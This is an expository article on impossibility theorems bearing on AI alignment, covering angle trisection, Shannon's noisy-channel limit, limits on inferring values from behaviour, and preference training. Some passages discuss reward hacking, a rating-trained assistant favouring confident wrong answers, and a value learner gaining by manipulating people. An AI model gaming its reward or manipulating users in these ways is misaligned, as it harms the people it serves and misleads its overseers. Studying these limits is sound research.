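# Impossibility theorems in AI alignment and which versions of the problem they bind

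## What an impossibility theorem rules out

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to what people intend or value. Most alignment research involves training, testing and monitoring actual systems. A smaller part is mathematical and includes impossibility theorems, which prove that no method can meet all of a stated set of requirements. Some of these theorems concern inferring a person's values from behaviour. Others concern measurable stand-ins for what people want, combining many people's preferences into one choice, or predicting harm from a program's code.

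Researchers disagree about what the theorems mean for alignment. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) concludes that the problem of controlling highly capable AI has no solution. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, but grants that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Others use such theorems to decide which requirement to relax. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) calls them "guidelines, reminders, and warnings", and *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves limits on how efficiently people and AI systems can reach agreement, then looks for conditions that make alignment more feasible.

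### The form of the theorem

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing can meet every requirement on a given list. It does not bind a project that gives up one of those requirements or never needed it. Brcic and Yampolskiy include this limit in their definition, under which an impossibility theorem demonstrates that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim".

Nancy Lynch set out to read every impossibility proof in distributed computing, the study of separate processes that have to cooperate, and counted more than a hundred in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989). She holds that each proof needs an exact description of the conditions a correct solution must satisfy and the means it may use. She writes that "it is not possible to fake an impossibility proof", whereas engineers can often design an algorithm without writing these down.

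One of her early cases is a result of Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard about two processes that share a resource only one of them may use at a time. The processes coordinate through a single shared variable. If the only demands are that they never use the resource together and that work continues, a variable with two values, "free" and "taken", is enough. Cremers and Hibbard proved that two values are not enough if there is also a fairness condition on who gets a turn, because under any algorithm there would be two situations that look identical to one of the processes but require it to act differently. Three values are enough to meet all the conditions, so a designer can add a third value or give up fairness without contradicting the theorem.

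An impossibility theorem can also depend on a requirement whose importance nobody notices. Lynch and two colleagues proved a limit on reliable message delivery over a channel that loses packets, when the packets can carry only a fixed number of different headers. The proof also assumed a bound on how many packets a message needs in the best case, which looked like a technicality. Other researchers then found an algorithm that works without that bound, but it is useless in practice because it needs more and more packets for each later message, so the network keeps slowing down.

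In ordinary speech, "impossible" has a looser meaning than it does in a theorem. Yampolskiy quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a mathematical proof "conditional on specified axioms" from saying that one sees no way to do something. A long record of failed attempts supports only the second kind of claim.

### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. He showed that each step with these tools amounts at most to solving a quadratic equation, so every length they can produce from a given unit is the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients that cannot be factored further and whose degree is a power of two.

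Now take an angle of 60 degrees, which the tools can draw. To trisect it is to construct a length equal to cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ, with θ = 20° and cos 60° = 1/2, shows that x = cos 20° satisfies

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

If this cubic factored over the rational numbers, one factor would be linear and the equation would have a rational root. The only candidates are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them is a root. So cos 20° has degree 3 over the rational numbers. Since 3 is not a power of two, cos 20° cannot be constructed with straightedge and compass.

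A single angle that a compass and straightedge cannot trisect rules out a method that works for all angles, but it doesn't rule out trisecting other angles. Trisecting 90 degrees is easy, because the tools can draw 30 degrees directly. For a whole number N, they can trisect an angle of 360/N degrees exactly when 3 does not divide N, so they can trisect 90, 72 and 45 degrees but not 120, 60 or 40.

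A ruler with two marks can trisect any angle, by a construction that goes back to Archimedes. Let the angle be a, with its corner at B, and extend one side backwards past B. On the other side, choose the point A whose distance from B equals the gap between the marks, and draw the circle round B through A. Slide the ruler, keeping it on A, until one mark lies on the circle, at C, and the other on the extended line, at D. The lengths AB, BC and CD are then equal, so the triangles ABC and BCD are isosceles. If the angle at D is b, the angle ACB is 2b, and so is the angle at A. Since a is the exterior angle of the triangle ABD at B, it equals 2b + b, so b is a third of a.

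The original tools can also trisect an angle approximately. Since 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, repeated halving gets arbitrarily close to a third of the angle. For 60 degrees, the sums are 15, 18.75, 19.69, 19.92 and 19.98 degrees, and each new term cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size.

### Sending messages over a noisy channel

The limit that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, found is much harder to get around. A channel is anything that carries symbols from a sender to a receiver, such as a wire or a radio link, and a noisy one alters some of them on the way. Write H(x) for the information that the sender puts in per second and H_y(x) for the uncertainty about the message that remains once the receiver has seen the output. The difference is what gets through, and the capacity C is the largest value the difference can take over all ways of using the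 channel:

C = max [H(x) − H_y(x)].

Suppose a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips each with a probability of 11 per cent, independently of the others. Its capacity per digit is 1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89, which is almost exactly half a bit, so its total capacity is about 500 bits a second.

If a sender transmits every digit three times over a noisy channel and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls from 11 to about 3.4 per cent, at a third of the speed. More repetition makes errors rarer still but drives the speed towards zero. Shannon proved that, at any fixed rate below capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as one likes. His proof averaged over randomly chosen codes and gave no practical recipe for building one. Engineers later found codes that come within a few thousandths of a decibel of the limit on one standard type of channel.

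If a source produces C + a bits a second, no code can send its output through a channel of capacity C and leave the receiver with less than a bits a second of uncertainty. If a code left only a − ε, the information getting through would be (C + a) − (a − ε) = C + ε, which exceeds C, by definition the most that can get through. This argument covers every code and doesn't depend on computing time, so a faster computer doesn't change the result.

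Tolerating a few failures does not help much either. Shannon showed that, for long messages, the achievable rate is C for any acceptable probability, strictly between 0 and 1, of misreading a whole message. In the long run, someone who accepts losing one message in ten can send no faster than someone who accepts losing one in a million. Jacob Wolfowitz strengthened this result in 1957 by proving that, above capacity, the probability of error tends to one as messages grow longer. A user who counts wrong digits instead of wrong messages can send somewhat faster than C. In the example, accepting 1 per cent of wrong digits raises the attainable rate from 500 to about 544 bits a second.

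A better channel, a slower rate or more information does help. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the original message and the garbled version and sends corrections over a second channel. If the sender uses the example channel at its full 1,000 digits a second, the corrections take 500 bits a second, which is the amount of information the noise destroys. If the second channel carries less than that, some errors must remain.

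### Three questions of scope

The two theorems have the same form, but a draughtsman can ignore Wantzel's while a telephone engineer has to plan around Shannon's. The difference comes from how each problem is formulated. A formulation sets out which cases a solution must cover, whether it may be approximate, and what information and resources it may use. These three scope questions apply to any impossibility theorem about alignment.

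Much of the literature argues from the worst case. Yampolskiy deliberately studies the control of a self-improving superintelligence, reasoning that a solution there would also work for easier systems. But an impossibility proof for the hardest system does not carry over to easier ones, and Yampolskiy himself gives a tic-tac-toe program as an example of a fully controllable one. Großmann also concedes that worst-case results leave room for success with restricted systems, but considers them the right test for anyone who asks for a general guarantee.

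*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) discusses conflicts between ethical principles that no single objective can reconcile. It rejects the reply that these conflicts can wait because present AI systems make only small changes to the world, noting that the same conflicts already appear in the decisions of bureaucracies and the software that supports them. Human feedback helps, but people also miss important principles, and a series of small decisions can lead to a bad outcome.

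Lynch observes that developers who encounter an impossibility proof usually keep going and settle for a method that works "with 'sufficiently high probability'". Randomized algorithms have got around several limits on deterministic ones. Großmann objects that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses and handles ten million requests a day fails ten times a day. That may be tolerable for a translation service, but not for a system where a single failure can spread or cannot be undone. Yampolskiy denies that partial safety exists at all for risks to humanity's survival.

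An impossibility theorem is stronger when it makes generous assumptions about information and resources. Nayebi derives one lower bound on the effort of reaching agreement for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, because a bound that holds under such favourable conditions is a warning about less favourable ones. A positive result under the same assumptions would be much less useful. More time and computing power can make up for a shortage of resources but not for missing information, which needs another source, such as Shannon's second channel.

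### An assistant trained on ratings

One example can introduce most of the terms that the alignment theorems use. Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions from the public. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, which here means how likely it is to give each possible answer to each question. Researchers use a reward function, which scores actions in situations, to represent what someone wants. Here it gives each pair of question and answer a number, with higher numbers for better answers.

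The company's true objective is answers that are correct and useful to the person who asked. Nobody can check this for every answer, so the company pays people to compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Their ratings are the proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Preference training uses these comparisons to change the policy. In its common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts which answer raters would prefer, then adjust the policy until its answers score highly. Other methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

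Imagine three answers to a medical question, with invented scores out of ten:

| Answer | Raters' score (proxy) | Real value to the patient (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and unhelpful | 3 | 2 |
| Correct, with careful qualifications | 7 | 9 |
| Confident, fluent and wrong | 9 | 1 |

As long as the assistant produces only the first two answers, training towards higher ratings makes it better. Once training is strong enough to find the third, the highest-rated answer is also the most harmful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised. The law is not a theorem, and Brcic and Yampolskiy mark it as unproven in their table of results. Proving anything about it requires stating how the proxy differs from the true objective and how strongly training optimises the proxy.

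The example also shows the difference between worst-case and typical performance. Suppose the trained assistant gives a harmful answer to ten of every million questions the public asks. It is almost flawless on typical questions but fails in the worst case, and someone who deliberately searches for a question that makes it fail may find one quickly. A company that promises no harmful answer to any possible question must handle every case without error. A proof that nobody can keep that promise does not settle whether the company can keep a weaker one, such as fewer than one harmful answer per 50,000 questions of the kind people asked last month.

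## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

The company in the last example asked people which answers they preferred. It could instead have watched what people do and looked for a reward function that explains it. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes the best way to control a system can recover the cost function it minimises, and that economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

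A robot that only copies an expert can use any reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour. But an assistant that acts for someone in new situations needs the right one, because two reward functions that both fit the observed behaviour may imply different behaviour in those situations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call the assistant's task "preference elicitation".

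### A perfectly rational person

Suppose a person always acts in the best way for what they want, and an observer knows their whole policy. The standard model of their situation is a Markov decision process. It has a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each state next. The person collects a reward R(s) in state s and multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step they have to wait. A path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

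Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Write P_π for the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a for the same table if the person always took action a. The policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The condition therefore means that no single change of action would lead, on average, to more valuable states. Many reward functions usually satisfy it, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects one reward function but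 gives no evidence that it is the person's own.

Some of this ambiguity comes only from the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any decision, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Reward shaping is less obvious. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one can choose any function Φ of the states, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, and leave the optimal policies unchanged. Along any path the additions come to

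(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each term cancels against the next. Every policy loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. One reward function might pay a commuter for entering a park and take back the equivalent when she leaves. It explains her route exactly as well as a function that ignores the park.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity according to whether further observation can remove it. Ambiguity is representational if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, as when one measures reward in dollars and the other in cents. It is experimental if the functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment the observer hasn't yet seen. Amin and Singh also don't expect a learner to recognise someone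 who is indifferent to everything, since such a person may do anything.

Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square y a little and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that it values y. In another, the agent prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

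An observer who can build any environment needs only a few experiments to infer an agent's values. The observer lets the agent choose between staying in one state for ever and staying in another, and the choice shows which state the agent values more. One experiment can compare many pairs at once, so a few knockout rounds identify the best and worst states. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent has no preference. Each round of adjustment halves the uncertainty about the value of every remaining state. With 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, the whole procedure takes about 30 experiments.

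Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic observer, who could only place walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

### Planners and rewards

Inference works in the mazes because the agent always makes the best choice, which people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing how well a person pursues their goals. They model the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

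"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer knows a person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help. Its theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

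Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it removes the remedy that worked for Amin and Singh. Observing behaviour in a new maze can rule out some reward functions only if the planner responds to rewards in a known way. Without that assumption, every reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how badly an assistant could do if it acted for the person anyway. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one, judged by the person's true reward function. They use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

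The bound follows from negating the reward function. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function for which it occurs, so that the best and worst policies under R differ by M. Suppose the assistant's policy scores d below the best policy under R. If the person wants R, the regret is d, but if the person wants −R, the worst policy becomes the best and the regret is M − d. At least one of these is M/2 or more, and the assistant cannot rule out either case because every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour.

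### Tea or coffee

A woman always chooses tea over coffee. Suppose each drink has a value to her between −1 and 1.

| Explanation | Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | Picks the drink with the higher value | 1 | −1 |
| Anti-rational coffee lover | Picks the drink with the lower value | −1 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Picks tea, whatever the values | 0 | 0 |

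All three rows predict tea every time. An assistant that pours tea has a regret of 0 if she is a rational tea lover and 2 if she is an anti-rational coffee lover. Pouring coffee reverses these figures. Tossing a coin to choose gives an average regret of 1 in both cases. The largest possible regret is 2, so the coin toss meets the bound exactly, and no method does better in the worst case.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't distinguish between the rows. She may pay extra for tea, walk across town for it and say "I love tea". An anti-rational coffee lover would also do all of this, since speaking is another action she gets wrong. Nobody would take this explanation seriously, but the reasons for rejecting it don't come from her behaviour.

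### Why simplicity does not help

Theorems showing that no learner can succeed often stop applying once the learner is assumed to prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference isn't enough to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program for the woman has to produce both her planner and her reward function.

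"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) constructs three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy π, though nobody would accept them as an account of a person. The first combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere. The second uses a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else. Under this pair, a student who misses a deadline wanted to miss it. The third reverses both parts, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and a reward function that gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else.

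The three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be. The shortest program for a pair that fits the policy becomes a program for the policy itself once we add a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so each has a program at most a small constant longer than that shortest program.

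A second argument starts with the explanation of a person's behaviour that people would accept, a planner p and a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do. Given −R, it recovers R and outputs p(R), the observed policy. The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits the behaviour equally well and has nearly the same length as (p, R), but its reward function is the opposite of what the person wants. In the example of the woman and her tea, simplicity barely distinguishes the tea lover from the coffee lover.

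A pair's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and all others are enormously long, and then the simplest pair would be the right one. Translating between two languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign add at most some small number c to the length. How small c has to be is a matter of intuition, and they note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

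The size of c matters because a simplicity preference usually halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. A difference of three bits therefore favours the simpler explanation by eight to one, and a difference of 20 bits by about a million to one. The result is strongest for languages that can reverse a sign in very few bits, as ordinary programming languages can.

Armstrong and Mindermann state their overall result informally and describe its two halves, the simplicity of the degenerate pairs and of the reversed pair, as "semi-formal". Both halves can be proved once one fixes c and accepts the language as reasonable. But the result also includes the conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason to believe this is that a full account of someone's irrationality needs a lot of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they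 will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that many people have looked for a simple rule that derives wants from behaviour, and none has succeeded.

The problem raised by the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, its reverse would be only slightly more complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length changes little, because slightly longer versions of the degenerate programs run almost as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner fails too, since each degenerate pair has a trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but one could build others that spread the complexity evenly, and they see no principled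 reason for the requirement.

### What the theorem asks for

The theorem is demanding on all three scope questions. It covers every conceivable planner, including ones unlike any human. Its bound is for the worst-case reward function, however unlikely. If an assistant has reason to think there is only a 1% chance that the person loves coffee, pouring tea has an expected regret of 0.02, although its worst-case regret is still 2. The theorem also assumes the observer has unlimited behavioural data but no other information. Like Shannon's limit on noisy channels, its bound can be changed by adding a second source of information, but not by adding computing power.

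A project can also stop trying to find the reward function. The ambiguity doesn't affect an assistant that only copies the woman, since every explanation predicts tea. But a copy repeats her mistakes and can't do better than she does at a task she finds hard. Armstrong and Mindermann mention outperforming people and moving to new environments among the reasons for wanting a reward function.

Another way to infer a person's values is to look at how their brain makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds strong cards, but Bob is acting very confident, and she must call his bet or fold. If she wants money, she might call because her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob, she might call because his manner convinces her that she will lose. The two reward functions are exactly opposite but lead to the same call. Someone who could read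 the procedure in her head would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. However, the observer would already have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody knows this for a human brain.

An observer who can influence the person may also have an incentive to manipulate them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases would look the same whether the buyers' reward function always favoured these products or the advertisements pushed them into acting against it. If the reward function that favours the products is very easy to satisfy, a learner that gives it even a small probability may gain by manipulating people more.

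### Assuming noisy rationality

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people usually choose what is better for them and sometimes make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When someone chooses between tea and coffee, the log-odds of tea equal β times the difference in value between tea and coffee. Someone who takes tea 73 per cent of the time has log-odds of about 1, which fits β = 1 and a difference of 1 in favour of tea. It fits β = −1 and a difference of 1 in favour of coffee equally well. Only the assumption that β is positive rules out the second explanation, because both predict the same choices.

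Skalse and Abate note that a learner with the correct Boltzmann model always infers a reward function that ranks policies in the same order as the person's own. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown for a closely related kind of noisy agent. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The other 10 numbers are the long-run values of the states, which the observer can choose freely. Watching the same agent under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, determines the rewards up to a single constant.

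These results require the person to behave as the model assumes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far real behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards go wrong. That analysis treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, whereas their 2024 paper measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank every policy alike. The ordinary distance between lists of numbers would be misleading because doubling every reward can produce a distant list without changing any decision, while two lists of tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

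This can happen with rare actions. Suppose a woman would accept a certain dangerous bargain only once in a million offers. With β = 1, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that refusing is better by 13.8 units. If she also presses the wrong button once in a thousand times, the learner sees her accept about once in a thousand offers and infers a gap of 6.9. Her slips have halved her apparent aversion, so an assistant that weighs the danger against other things will accept the danger too readily.

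Assuming perfect rationality is even worse. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that model is not robust to any kind of misspecification, whereas the noisy models are robust to several. Misspecification is also a problem for more recent methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the calculation to standard prediction tasks, but acknowledges that if the behaviour model is wrong, the recovered reward may not be the person's own.

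### Assuming a known bias, or learning it

People also err in systematic ways, and an observer who knows the bias can allow for it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who wrongly attributes the delay to a weakness for immediate pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant with that belief might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

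A bias that the observer understands can even help the observer infer a person's values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can identify it.

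Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. The theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or the person is close to rational. Without one of the last two assumptions, a learner could still conclude that a skilled person was trying to fail.

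The study simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others had one of five biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples, and an optimal planner then acted on them. The score is the percentage of the greatest possible true reward that the planner collected. The table gives average scores, which can be negative.

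| Method | All 12 simulated types | Perfectly rational type | Noisily rational type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Neural network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner learned from a near-rational start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
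| Exact planning calculation, assumes rationality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but that a neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When the simulated person was rational, the exact calculation scored 98.1 per cent and the planner learned from known goals scored 86.9. They judged this loss larger than the benefit of learning. Their full results support this less clearly, because the exact calculation did far worse when people chose noisily and scored lower than the learned planner overall.

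The fifth row bears most directly on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which implies that a learner can predict people's behaviour well without learning their goals. Without the near-rational start, the learner recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet it was the best of all at predicting what they would do. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfectly rational type's actions, against 63.6 per cent for the version with the near-rational start.

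All of these results come from simulations in which each person had one fixed bias. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. That would weaken the assumption that lets a learner apply what it learns in one task to another.

### Asking people what they prefer

Preference training relies on stated preferences, but these do not avoid the problem. Answering a question is also an action, so an answer is evidence of what someone wants only under an assumption about how they answer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which applies noisy rationality to comparisons. Under this model, the more two answers differ in value, the more reliably people choose the better one.

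Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who have limited attention. The log-odds of choosing one answer over another are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a pull towards one option unrelated to its value, for example because of its position on the page. An even split of votes can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, like the confident and wrong medical answer in the earlier example.

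Votes alone cannot separate the three quantities, because for any proposed set of values, some pulls η explain all the votes exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem with attention and habit in place of the planner.

Even without any such pull, uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, A beats C in 60 per cent, and B beats C in 88 per cent because the fault in C is obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and no single scale fits them, since A's lead over C should equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. The standard method finds the scores that fit best. In Xing's approximation for small log-odds, with C at 0, A scores about 1.07 and B about 1.33, so the second-best answer ranks first. The exact calculation gives the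 same order, and collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't change it.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could produce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent on average, and a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. The effect is small and weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win each. The votes also mix different people and different questions, which can produce cycles without any lapse of attention.

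Additional measurements can supply some of the information that votes leave out. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars lay closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 over the clearest cases. Because people were judging angles rather than values, this shows only that the method could work. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer both an average value and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine these, but they become identifiable once the data also include two judgements of each answer against fixed standards.

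Other researchers adjust how rational they assume raters are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods that fit one value of the rationality parameter β to all feedback or vary it with the difficulty of the question. It argues that bias also depends on the answers a rater sees. Each refinement replaces a crude assumption about people with a more detailed one, which can also be wrong.

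### How people read one another

An obvious objection to the theorem is that people infer each other's wants every day. A host who sees a guest reach for the tea doesn't consider that she might hate it. Observers also tend to agree about what someone wants, and in many cases about whether someone has acted against their own interests. This would be hard to explain if inferring wants from behaviour were impossible.

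Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. Since people do infer each other's values, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they cannot have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. The logic of the reply is sound, and it makes the theorem much less discouraging because it shows that a workable set of assumptions exists. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions, combined with enough data, will settle the rest.

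Some tasks need more detailed assumptions than others. To choose tea for the woman, an assistant needs only to assume that people mostly pick what they like. Deciding whether the student should have started earlier, or whether someone who keeps buying lottery tickets is making a mistake, requires detailed assumptions about human error, and people agree less about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change the values people report. An assistant that relies on human judgements of what counts as a mistake therefore has to choose whose judgements to use, a problem that belongs with the theorems on combining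 preferences.

The observer also has to make assumptions about a person's beliefs. The woman may take tea because she wrongly thinks the coffee is decaffeinated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity in artificial agents. An agent's behaviour only partly determines the model of the world it acts on, which limits how well anyone can predict its behaviour after its circumstances change.

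### Whether language models acquire the assumptions

Much of the text used to train language models consists of people explaining each other's behaviour. Novels give characters' motives, and advice columns tell readers when they are deceiving themselves. A model that predicts such text well has to predict that a regular tea drinker likes tea. Training on human text therefore plausibly gives a model something close to the assumptions that people share, without anyone writing them down.

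This would not contradict the theorem. Written judgements are also behaviour, and the data don't establish that they are true. A developer who treats people's explanations as a good guide to what other people want is making a normative assumption, though a fairly sensible one. That assumption carries over the faults in the explanations, including people's blind spots about their own biases. Even if a model can state what the woman wants, preference training may reward it for doing something else.

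Evidence that a model gives humanlike explanations would support the hypothesis but not settle it. The 2025 work on predicting agents gives a reason for caution, since a model that matches human judgements in familiar cases may rely on different assumptions that show up only in new ones. A later section covers systems that behave alike under test. Xing's analysis of the Chatbot Arena votes is about how people judge models' answers, so it bears on the quality of the training signal but doesn't show what models absorb from text.

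A more direct test would use choices made by people whose motives and biases the experimenters know. A model would infer what each person wanted, and the experimenters would compare its answers with the true motives and with the guesses of human observers. If the model made the same mistakes as the observers, that would suggest it had learned how people explain behaviour, errors included. If it was more accurate than the observers, it would be drawing on something more than their shared assumptions.

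## When optimising a proxy is guaranteed not to harm the true objective

A company that cannot recover exactly what people want could still train its assistant on a proxy that leaves some things out, as long as a higher proxy score never means a worse result for the people the assistant serves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this condition and proves that hardly any proxy meets it.

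*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines a proxy and a true reward function as hackable if one policy has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable, and switching to a policy with higher expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy can still give two policies equal expected reward when their expected true rewards differ.

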